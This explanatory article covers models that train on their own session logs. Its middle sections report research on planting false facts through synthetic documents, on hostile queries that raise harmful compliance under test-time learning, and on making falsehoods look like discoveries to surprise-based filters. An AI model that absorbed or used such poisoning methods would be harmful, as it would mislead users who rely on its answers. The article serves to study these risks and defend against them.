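# Why a model that learns from its own sessions needs provenance and retention checks

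## How a model learns from its own sessions

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in most products they then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. A correction works only while its text remains in the prompt, the input that the model receives. Some developers now log the model's sessions with users, turn part of the log into training data and use it to adjust the weights, overnight in some systems and several times a day in others.

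A session is one period of use, including everything the user, the model and its tools wrote. Consolidation means training the model's weights on material from past sessions so that the model can use it without having it in the prompt. The term comes from memory research, where it means the transfer of new memories from a fast store in the hippocampus to a slower, more lasting one in the neocortex.

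### Weights, adapters and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, 0.5 adds about 0.69 and 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a few tokens with very low probabilities can outweigh many with high ones. Training calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats with the next batch of text. One full pass through the training text is an epoch.

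A low loss on the training text may only mean that the model has memorised it. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and compute the same average on it. This is the held-out loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

The weights sit in large matrices, and the same weights serve many kinds of output. New training can therefore overwrite old abilities, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rewriting all the weights every night is also expensive and awkward to undo. An adapter is a cheaper route: a small set of added weights that developers train while the base model stays fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026), a paper on training such adapters one after another, gives the formula, which for a single adapter reads

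$$W = W^0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W^0$ is the original matrix, $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 at rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 128,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in $W^0$. Deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly. While the adapter is in place, the product $BA$ enters the calculation for every input, including inputs unrelated to the training material, so the model's behaviour can change even though the base is frozen.

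### One update, from log to release

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline, intended for a coding assistant, that shows most of the steps. During the day, the assistant keeps new facts and corrections in its prompt. Overnight, the pipeline trains them into an adapter, and the prompt starts empty in the morning.

A model that learns from its own sessions learns from their logs. One experiment used ten software projects, each beginning with a conversation of roughly 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 generated the conversations, so they included no real developer's work. A live system also has to select which parts of its traffic to learn from. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that updates a personal agent while people use it. The framework's server attaches a session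 identifier to each request and trains only on the agent's main replies and tool results, leaving out side traffic such as the agent's memory housekeeping.

The next step is selection. The judge is whatever decides which attempts become training examples, and admission is the decision to let a record into the training data. In the pipeline of Dennis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 does the selecting by going through each transcript in three independent passes and extracting short statements of lessons from mistakes, the user's standing preferences, and facts about the project. After merging the passes and dropping duplicates, the researchers had about 920 statements per project. They describe no step that checks whether a statement is true.

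Other systems judge attempts instead of extracting facts. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small agent that works through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, who reacts in words to each attempt. A judge then picks which attempts will train that night's adapter, and the experiments vary only the judge. In OpenClaw-RL, a separate model reads the user's next message and scores the reply before it as +1, −1 or 0. Any such judge can err. An especially important error is a wrong lesson, in which a failed or rejected attempt gets through and the model trains on it as if it were a good example.

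In the third step, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites the selected material as training examples. For each statement, it writes 20 short exchanges that the user might later have with the assistant, varying the questions and tone. To justify the repetition, Dennis and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that models trained on a single wording of a fact memorise the sentence but often cannot answer a differently phrased question about it. Because the three passes overlap, each idea appears in about 40 to 60 exchanges, and each project yields about 18,000 exchanges.

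This step also multiplies mistakes. `hmac.new()` is the ordinary constructor of a module in Python's standard library, but one of the lessons that Dennis and colleagues print as an example is that the function doesn't exist and that programmers should call `hmac.digest()` instead. The error may have come from the generated conversation or from the extraction, but either way this step turns it into twenty exchanges that teach it. The researchers also give the claim as an example of the facts they test, so a model that repeated it would score a point.

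A false statement of this kind is an example of contamination, which occurs when false, untrusted or rejected session content enters what the model learns, whether or not anyone planted it. To trace the statement back, an operator would need its provenance, a record of who or what wrote it, in which session, and what it was derived from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, defines provenance similarly, as the source, timestamp and transformation behind a stored item. It mainly covers records that an agent keeps outside its weights, where each item remains a separate entry.

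In machine learning, "contamination" can also mean the leaking of test questions into training data, which inflates scores. Test-set leakage is a clearer name for that. In *G-CAST*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) retrain a shopping agent at Alibaba. They report "data decontamination", by which they mean that they kept their evaluation queries out of all training. This step does not check the logs for false claims.

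Training is the most routine part. Dennis and colleagues fit a rank-16 LoRA to the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and train it for 8 epochs on the synthetic exchanges. This takes about an hour and a half per project on an A100, a data-centre processor, or just over eight hours on a consumer graphics card. They estimate the total cost on rented hardware at about five US dollars per user per night.

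New weights should pass an acceptance test before they go live. Dennis and colleagues don't describe one. A test that takes little compute is to compare held-out loss before and after the update and reject the update if the loss has risen by more than a set amount. "Damage gate" is a descriptive label for such a rule, not an established term. The result depends on whether the test uses the mean or the median loss. In their experiment, changes in the mean loss per token across epochs conflicted with changes in accuracy, while changes in the median matched them. A fuller test would also measure retention, which is how much the model can still do or recall of what it could before the update.

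Yu and colleagues do test for this. Each candidate model must pass an evaluation on both the new tasks and all earlier ones, and their checks rejected three candidates during deployment. Releasing a model then only requires swapping files. The agent in *Learning through Discernment* loads the previous night's adapter each morning, and OpenClaw-RL sends new weights to the serving machine at set points, so users never wait for training.

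### What survives in weights and in summaries

Dennis and colleagues tried to outperform compaction, which some coding assistants use to handle long conversations. When the prompt fills up, the assistant replaces the older text with a summary. The researchers imitated this with a compression ratio of six to one, taken from a blog post about Anthropic's Claude Code. They summarized the text three times, each time adding about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project afterward. Then they asked the model 1,146 questions about the original conversations.

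| What the model had to go on | All questions | Preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (floor) | 11.8% | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Summary after three rounds, plus new work | 36.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| Adapter only, empty prompt | 80.4% | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| Full original conversation (ceiling) | 90.1% | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% |

Most of the loss from summarising came in the first round, when accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. The adapter retained preferences best, doing slightly better on them than the full conversation in the prompt. It retained details such as configuration values and bug fixes less well, but still more than twice as often as the summaries, which tend to drop them.

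The gap is too large to be noise, and it appeared in all ten projects. It is less clear how well the result would carry over to real use. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, extracted the facts, composed the training exchanges, wrote the test questions and graded the answers, so the training material and the test reflect the same model's choices about what to ask and how to phrase it. The researchers also chose 8 epochs by comparing twelve checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on the test questions themselves, which somewhat inflates the adapter's score. And they compared the adapter only with summaries. An assistant that searched a file of saved notes when needed might have scored far higher than 36.8%, and that is the more relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to change the weights at all.

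Dennis and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at 80 to 82% as further conversations accumulated, but for each measurement they trained a fresh adapter on the facts from every conversation so far. Because they never trained one night's adapter on top of the last, the result does not show how much a chain of nightly updates would erase. They also ran no general benchmark of knowledge or coding, because they argue that consolidation deliberately directs the model's capacity towards one user. They acknowledge that nobody measured whether the adapter disturbs the base model's refusals or safety behaviour, and they recommend auditing every adapter before production use.

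### Who updates weights from use

According to Dennis and colleagues, personal assistants overwhelmingly leave each user's weights frozen and store what they remember as text. Many of the agents surveyed by Ding and colleagues also adapt without retraining, by storing experience and reusing it. Training on live traffic is a minority practice in late 2026, though *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes it as increasing. Most public information about the practice comes from the companies that do it, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures.

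The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor built around language models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses users' acceptances and rejections of its suggestions for reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. In Jain's simplified illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Cursor took between an hour and a half and two hours to roll out a new checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer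 suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates all the model's weights, runs evaluations to catch regressions, and ships the checkpoint if the results are good. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The gains are small, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

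Other companies train less often. Shopify, the e-commerce company, fine-tuned a model that turns merchants' plain-language requests into automated workflows. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-32B for Automated Workflow Generation from Natural Language* (2026), a second-hand summary, Shopify retrains the model once a week, which closed a 35% gap in how often merchants activated the workflows. Yu and colleagues found that as Alibaba's shopping agent grew from 4 tools to 23, a model left without updates fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on their reward scale. The start-up Trajectory sells retraining as a service. It periodically retrains open models on the failures of its clients' systems, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), and its clients include the customer-support company Decagon.

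One reason to leave a model's weights unchanged is trust. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, and a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes another objection, that prompts may soon hold months of experience, which would make weight updates unnecessary. Even Arize's *8 continual learning tools for AI agents* recommends training weights only for gaps that remain after a developer has fixed the prompt and the surrounding software.

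Cursor, Shopify and Alibaba each describe training a model that many customers share, while the nightly adapter for a single user is still a research design. If each user has their own adapter, a false statement in the log misleads the person whose session it came from, but in a shared model it can mislead every user.

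## How untrusted text reaches the weights

A session log contains text from several sources. Suppose a shop worker asks an assistant how long a supplier accepts returns. The assistant searches the web, finds a page that wrongly lists 90 days instead of 30, and replies, "The supplier accepts returns for 90 days." The claim is now in the log twice, in the tool result and in the assistant's reply, and the page's author needed no access to the service to put it there. An email the user pastes in or a figure the user misremembers gets into the log just as easily. Whether the claim changes the weights depends on which parts of the log the developer trains on and whether another model rewrites them first.

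### Why a false sentence trains as well as a true one

Training on a sentence makes that sentence more probable. At each position the model gives every candidate token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$ that add up to 1. The derivative of the loss at that position with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others. Say that after "accepts returns for" the model gives "30" a probability of 0.70 and "90" a probability of 0.02. If the training text reads "90", the derivative is −0.98 for "90" and +0.70 for "30". A training step moves against the derivative, so it pushes "90" up and "30" down. The supplier's real policy appears nowhere in the calculation.

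A model trained on a false claim can use it in other tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts. For each one, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. The trained models mostly relied on the false fact in tasks like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Their agreement with the false facts fell only slightly when the prompt warned them that their recent training contained something false and told them to reason from first principles. Claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were more fragile.

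The researchers also varied the apparent source of each claim. Documents had about the same effect whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, but repeating the claim clearly and consistently mattered a great deal. So a developer cannot assume that training will give less weight to a claim from an anonymous forum post.

These experiments used far more text than one web page supplies. Uptake typically began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. *Propensities Please* (2026), which plants facts by a similar method, used two million tokens in 1,000 documents. Its models typically answered 0% of questions about the planted facts before training and more than 80% afterwards. Training once on one false sentence has a very small effect by comparison, and the steps that repeat the sentence are the greater worry.

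### What a loss mask leaves out

Developers of agents rarely train on the whole log. They apply a loss mask, a list with one entry per token that determines which tokens count. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a paper on image-reasoning models that call tools, writes the masked loss as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $m_t = 1$ for the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and $m_t = 0$ for the user's text and for whatever the tools returned. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training framework for tool-using agents, gives tool calls a weight of 2, because a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose, and also gives tool results and user turns 0.

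The mask is usually meant to improve the agent. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a model that trains on tool results learns to make up a tool's output instead of calling the tool, while the loss falls smoothly. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, adds that such a model would also memorise the contents of particular databases. Neither reason concerns false claims, and the mask is a poor filter for them.

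In the supplier example, the mask gives the web page a weight of 0 and the assistant's reply a weight of 1. The reply contains the false number, so the training step raises the probability that the assistant will write it. The mask is designed to sort text by who entered it in the log, so it treats a stranger's claim as the assistant's text once the assistant has restated it. The model also still reads the masked page while predicting the reply. As *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, masked input therefore affects the updates even though the loss never covers it.

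The model learns more from the restated claim if the page is no longer in its context during training. With the page in context, "90" is easy to predict. If the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the derivative is only −0.05, and the step mostly strengthens the habit of repeating what a page contains. Without the page, the probability drops back to 0.02, the derivative is −0.98, and the model has to produce the number from its weights.

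Consolidation deliberately trains a model to work without the source text in its context. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a direct method. A teacher model reads the prompt with some added context, a student model answers the same prompt without that context, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The objective has no term that separates true sentences in the context from false ones, so training moves both into the weights.

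Some pipelines do not mask the user's messages. The *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for a common training library, describes training on the assistant's messages alone as an option that the developer has to switch on. Dennis and colleagues passed each question and answer as a single sequence to the default loss. When Slocum and colleagues planted false facts through generated chats instead of documents, masking the user's half reduced the uptake compared with training on both halves. But the model still trains on the assistant's half, which contains the answer in a pipeline that writes its own training exchanges.

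### Updates that favour surprising text

Other systems train only on what the user types. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, adapt a model to a new subject using questions without answers. They argue that lowering the loss on a question usually also raises the probability of its answer, because the same weights produce both. They tested this on 400 batches of questions and answers by comparing the directions in which each loss would move the weights (the gradients). The two directions did not conflict in 98.75% of the batches.

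Their method gives more weight to text that the model finds harder to predict. Write $s(x)$ for the log-perplexity of a text, which is its average loss per token in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. The weight is

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda\, e^{\,s(x)-s_0} & \text{if } s(x) > s_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.10 and the threshold $s_0$ to 3. They skip a text at 2.9 nats entirely. One at 4 nats gets a weight of about 0.27 and one at 6 nats about 2.0. Two extra nats multiply the weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

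The printed formula is steeper still because it applies this weight to the perplexity $e^{s}$, not its logarithm. Differentiating $e^{s}$ gives another factor of $e^{s}$, so two extra nats would multiply the gradient by about 55, other things being equal. In practice, a heavily weighted text moves the model's parameters less than 55 times as far, because the researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.

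Ordinary training already gives surprising tokens a larger push. In the example above, the push on the score of "90" was 0.98 because the model hardly expected it, while a token with a probability of 0.9 would have received a push of 0.1. *ExpShield* (2024) builds on this by hypothesizing that models memorize a text mainly through its hard-to-predict tokens. Weighting whole texts by surprise adds to training's existing preference for surprising tokens.

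On Llama 3 8B, training on the questions without weighting raised scores in four subjects by 30 to 84% relative to the original model. The weighting added a further 0.6 to 5.1%, so an operator who dropped it would lose little on tests like these. Hu and colleagues also worked with benchmark questions, where a surprising text was usually about an unfamiliar subject. In a live log, a text may instead be surprising because it is wrong.

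Choi (2026) argues in *Autolearn* that a model's surprise at a passage cannot be used to distinguish discoveries from fabrications. Choi gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 60 short science passages: 20 on familiar facts, 20 on real discoveries made after its training, and 20 on plausible falsehoods. Surprise averaged 1.25 nats per token for the familiar passages and about 2.2 for the other two groups, so a threshold of 1.65 picked out all 40 unfamiliar passages. The discoveries and falsehoods differed by only 0.12 standard deviations. Choi wrote the falsehoods to be hard to separate by surprise, so the result shows that someone planting a false claim can make it look like a discovery on this measure, but not that errors in general look like discoveries.

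Choi's pipeline then has the model question itself about each passage and check whether every causal step is plausible. Of the 20 discoveries, 14 passed every question, as did 13 of the 19 falsehoods he could test. When a passage failed partway, the answers that had already passed still went into the training data. Even so, training on the question-and-answer pairs did little damage. The model answered 42.1% of direct questions about the falsehoods correctly before training and between 42 and 53% afterward, depending on the learning rate. The test was small, so scores move in steps of about five points, and the training was light, with roughly seven items per passage and usually one pass through them. Choi attributes the limited damage to the question-and-answer format, which made the model work through each claim.

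Deliberately hostile input is a harder case. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied Hu and colleagues' update rule to four open models. They found that learning from hostile queries raised harmful compliance by an average of 13 percentage points compared with matched sessions without updates.

### How rewriting removes doubt

Suppose the assistant had been more careful and replied, "One page gives 90 days, but I could not confirm it." Training on that reply unchanged would teach the model the doubt along with the number. But many systems first condense the session into short statements, which can remove the doubt. The evidence for this comes from agents that store memories as text and whose weights never change.

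In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. From a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, mem0 produced the fact "Alice's clearance is admin". Both products turned all ten hedged remarks that Kwon planted into flat statements, while a control that stored each message word for word kept every hedge. When the prompt included the flat statement about Alice, each of five models approved 81% of a set of access requests that should all have been denied given her real status. When the prompt instead said "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models approved none of the requests, and the other three approved between 24% and 40%.

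This can go wrong even when nobody plants anything. In another test, someone mentions early in a session that Alice is an administrator, and she is later demoted to viewer. When the session included the demotion, both products, mem0 and LangMem, stored her new status and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When the demotion happened outside the session, both stored the old remark as fact, with no indication of its age, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The scenarios were built by hand and each figure comes from 16 requests, so the exact rates mean little outside this test. The contrast between the two conditions is more useful, because a user's circumstances often change between sessions and no single log records the change.

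A strong model might catch errors as it rewrites. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested this with an agent running Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models available. Every night, the agent condensed that day's transcript into a text memory. Before each rewrite, Zou altered a share of the messages. In some runs the changes introduced plausible wrong details, including messages copied from an earlier day, and in others they introduced passages or scattered words from *Moby-Dick*. After ten nights, the agent answered questions about the original conversations.

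| Share of messages altered | Recall with wrong details | Recall with random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Results varied by two to five points across the three conversation histories, so only the drop at 40% is clear. The model identified the random text and left it out. In one random-text run that Zou inspected, the model's memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although the instructions had never mentioned corruption. The memory from a run with wrong details held one such note. An intact copy of the correct answer did not help much in the wrong-detail runs. When at least one message with the correct answer survived beside an altered one, the agent answered 40% of the questions correctly in those runs, compared with 79% in the random-text runs.

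Zou tested one model on three histories, and no session log is 40% wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that the rewriting model is a poor filter, because it removes the least harmful text and keeps more harmful text such as the "90 days".

### How often one mistake gets trained

Neither Kwon nor Zou changed any weights, so the implications of their findings for consolidation have to be inferred. Dennis and colleagues require the statements they extract to be concise and testable, and the same kind of condensing turned hearsay about Alice into a fact. "The supplier accepts returns for 90 days" meets that requirement better than "One page gives 90 days, but nobody has confirmed it." Dennis and colleagues did not measure how many hedges survived.

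With 20 exchanges per statement and 8 epochs, their model trains on a single false statement 160 times. That is the likely count for an error made in only one of the three extraction passes. A false statement in the transcript itself would probably appear in all three, and at 40 to 60 exchanges per idea, the model would train on it 320 to 480 times. One epoch of training on the raw log would have included the same sentence once or twice. A loss mask would not reduce the count, because each exchange puts the claim in the assistant's answer.

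Other work suggests that the repetition matters. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that adapters memorised documents better when trained on synthetic examples made from them, and better again with each increase in the number of examples. Slocum and colleagues found the same trend for false facts. With the total number of documents fixed, more varied documents left the answers to direct questions about the same but made the false fact spread much further into related tasks. The varied questions that Dennis and colleagues train on should therefore help a false fact carry over to new wordings as much as they help a true one.

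How firmly a model learns a mistake probably depends on what it knew before. A few hundred short exchanges are far fewer than the thousands of documents that Slocum and colleagues needed, but their false facts mostly had to displace something the model had already learned, whereas the assistant's model has learned nothing about one supplier's returns policy. The adapters of Dennis and colleagues recalled most project facts of that kind, and a false one should be about as easy to learn as a true one. The next morning, the assistant may state the 90-day figure without looking anything up, and the next night's log would then record the claim as the assistant's own, with no mention of the web page.

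One partial remedy is to include the model's doubts in the training examples. When a passage fails one of the model's checks, Choi's pipeline writes an item with the claim, a statement that the model is uncertain about it, and the reason. In his main run, 21 of the 272 training items were of this kind. He did not test separately whether they made the model more cautious.

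## How failed work becomes a lesson

A log also includes failed work. Suppose the shop worker asks the assistant to reorder a shirt, and the assistant clicks through the supplier's site without ever placing the order. A loss mask keeps every step of that attempt because the assistant produced it, and training on those steps makes the same failure more likely. When a task has a clear outcome, such as a program passing or failing its tests, a developer can train only on the successes. Most everyday requests have no clear outcome, so the user, the model itself or a second model has to guess which attempts succeeded.

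### Why weak learners need strict judges

Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $t$ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts by mistake, known as the false accept rate. The share of wrong lessons in the training data is then

$$w = \frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + st}$$

A hypothetical model succeeds at 13% of its tasks, and a judge accepts 60% of its successes and 5% of its failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 130 succeed and the judge accepts 78 of them. The other 870 fail and the judge accepts about 44 of those. Wrong lessons therefore make up 36% of the training data, even though the judge rejected 95% of the failures. If the judge accepted only 1% of failures, the share would drop to 10%.

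| Attempts that succeed | Wrong lessons at 5% false accepts | Wrong lessons at 1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 24% |
| 13% | 36% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 1% |

If training on failures makes the model worse, the next night's lessons are worse too. When a model's success rate falls from 13% to 5%, the share of its lessons that are wrong rises from 36% to 61%, even with the same judge. Likewise, a model that improves gets a smaller share of wrong lessons, so two models that start out alike can end up performing very differently.

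The table keeps the judge's error rates fixed, which favors strong models because their failures can be harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, cites a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

### A shopping agent that judges its own work

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp measured how different judges affect a model over many nights. The study covers 127 simulated runs of up to a year, with about 351,000 attempts. The learners are two small versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Most runs use the smaller one on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has at most 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a shopper's request. Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the product fits the request, and a reward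 below 0.5 counts as a failure. The exam has 50 tasks that the agent never trains on, and the exam score is the average reward times 100.

Before training, the 0.6B model scored about 13. It bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the others. Kongsilp then compared four judges and a control without training, with five 14-day runs for each.

| Who decided what to learn | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation across runs |
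|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model, looking at its own steps | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model, also given the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The self-judging models did well at first. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for the true outcome. By day 14, all nine self-judging runs that finished had fallen below their day-7 scores. With so few runs, the result for the model looking at its own steps is not reliably better than no training.

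More time did not help. Kongsilp ran the version with the user's words for a year. The average score of its five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes scored between 55 and 64 from day 14 to the end of the year. Changing the adapter made little difference either. Four designs scored 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14, including one that halved the learning rate every four days and one that froze each adapter after two days and started another.

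The agent learned the simple skill of finishing a purchase. With the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99% of exam tasks by day 14, but its average reward per purchase fell from 67 to 63. In the runs that collapsed, the agent unlearned this skill. The skill's simplicity explains how three of the five runs that used the user's verdict could reach 54 to 61 with no more than seven lessons per run. Subtler skills may need more lessons, and a few bad lessons may damage them less.

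The comparison also has a confound. In runs not judged by true outcome, the agent got one retry with a hint whenever the judge rejected an attempt. If the judge accepted the retry, it became a lesson and also part of a preference pair, which trains the model to favour the second attempt over the first. The runs judged by true outcome had neither retries nor pairs, so some of the decline under self-judging may come from this extra training. Kongsilp ran no self-judging agent without it.

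### Thanks for a failed attempt

A separate model can judge by reading the user's reaction, much as OpenClaw-RL scores each reply from the user's next message. Kongsilp used another, frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B for this, so the agent's training could not change it. The first version read reactions from a simulated shopper who used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. It accepted at most seven lessons per run, and its runs averaged 39.7 on day 14 and showed none of the decline seen under self-judging.

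The next shopper was more lifelike. When the agent bought nothing, this shopper gave up about half the time, often politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, got nothing, and replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second version of the reader gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence. Three of its five runs learned from one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 on the next day's exam, and never recovered. After that, they produced almost only failures, which made up 96 to 100% of everything they learned from.

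Lesson length made this worse because each step of an attempt in these runs was a separate training example. An attempt that ended without a purchase used all 15 steps, while a successful purchase took 3 or 4, so one failure could outweigh four successes. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, weighting every lesson equally and training only after five new lessons, but two of five runs still collapsed.

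The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions from the earlier runs, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Only the ratio of $f$ to $t$ affects the share of wrong lessons in the formula above, so the drop in misreadings outweighs the missed acceptances. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

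The test of the third version is not independent, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers reply. A larger reader might not avoid the problem. When Qwen3-32B, which labelled the reader's training data, was given politely unhappy reactions that it had written, it classified about half of them as approval.

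The three versions of the reader had 20 runs on WebShop in total. Seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. A run trained on at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of its training.

This is stronger evidence than the study's main correlation. Over 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score. But low skill partly causes the high share, because a run that has already collapsed can only produce failures. On the first night, by contrast, all the runs were still at about the same level. Most of the correlation also comes from differences between judges, since among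 the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures hardly differed between good and bad runs.

### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right, but real users often don't. Kongsilp tested this situation on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the customer and sees only the conversation. One customer, who had asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, thanked it warmly although it had not completed the task, and the reader correctly took this as sincere approval.

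Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. In the three runs with the 1.7B model, the share of exam tasks completed fell from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, the true-outcome runs all ended at 35%, while the runs that learned from reactions averaged 2%. The share of exam tasks completed fell less in the runs with the 0.6B model, from 21% to 15%, perhaps because they learned from only about two conversations a day.

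Reading reactions better would not fix this, because the customer did not know the answer. Cursor has an advantage with its edit suggestions because a programmer can look at one before accepting it, though a bug may only show up later. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only where the user could check the result, and suggests using delayed evidence such as returned items and cancelled bookings.

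These results come from simulated customers and three runs per condition. With the 1.7B model, the overall gap between runs trained on true outcomes and runs trained on reactions (13% against 4%) is not statistically significant, although the airline gap is very large.

### Why correct lessons were not enough

The true-outcome runs on τ²-bench learned only from successes, and they also got worse overall, from 23% to 13% with the 1.7B model. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where the small model succeeded most often. A judge that accepts only successes tilts the training data towards what the model can already do. Airline scores rose from 28% to 35%, while telecom, which the agent never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Retail fell from 11% to 6%, which is within the noise of a 40-task exam. Telecom fell in all six true-outcome runs across both model sizes, but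 τ²-bench had no run without training, so each run can only be compared with its own first day.

Even when a model's lessons are mostly clean, there can be too few of them. Kongsilp extended the WebShop runs with the third reader to 60 days. The four runs that had not collapsed scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, although failures made up just 2 to 10% of their lessons. Because the reader accepted only 10 to 13% of their good attempts, these runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in runs that used the true outcome. Self-judging runs had fallen to the same low level by day 60.

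Runs in the earlier experiment held their gains to day 14 on even fewer lessons, so scarcity may not explain the decline. A run that received only two true successes a day would settle the question, but Kongsilp did not include one. Until someone tests this, a strict judge appears to prevent sudden collapse but may not prevent slow decline.

### How widely one comment should apply

So far the judge has only given yes-or-no verdicts. A real comment can combine a correction, a personal preference and a new request, and each calls for a different update. If the shop worker says, "That total is wrong, and put it in a table, I'm reading on my phone," the assistant should learn to always get totals right, but not to answer everyone in tables.

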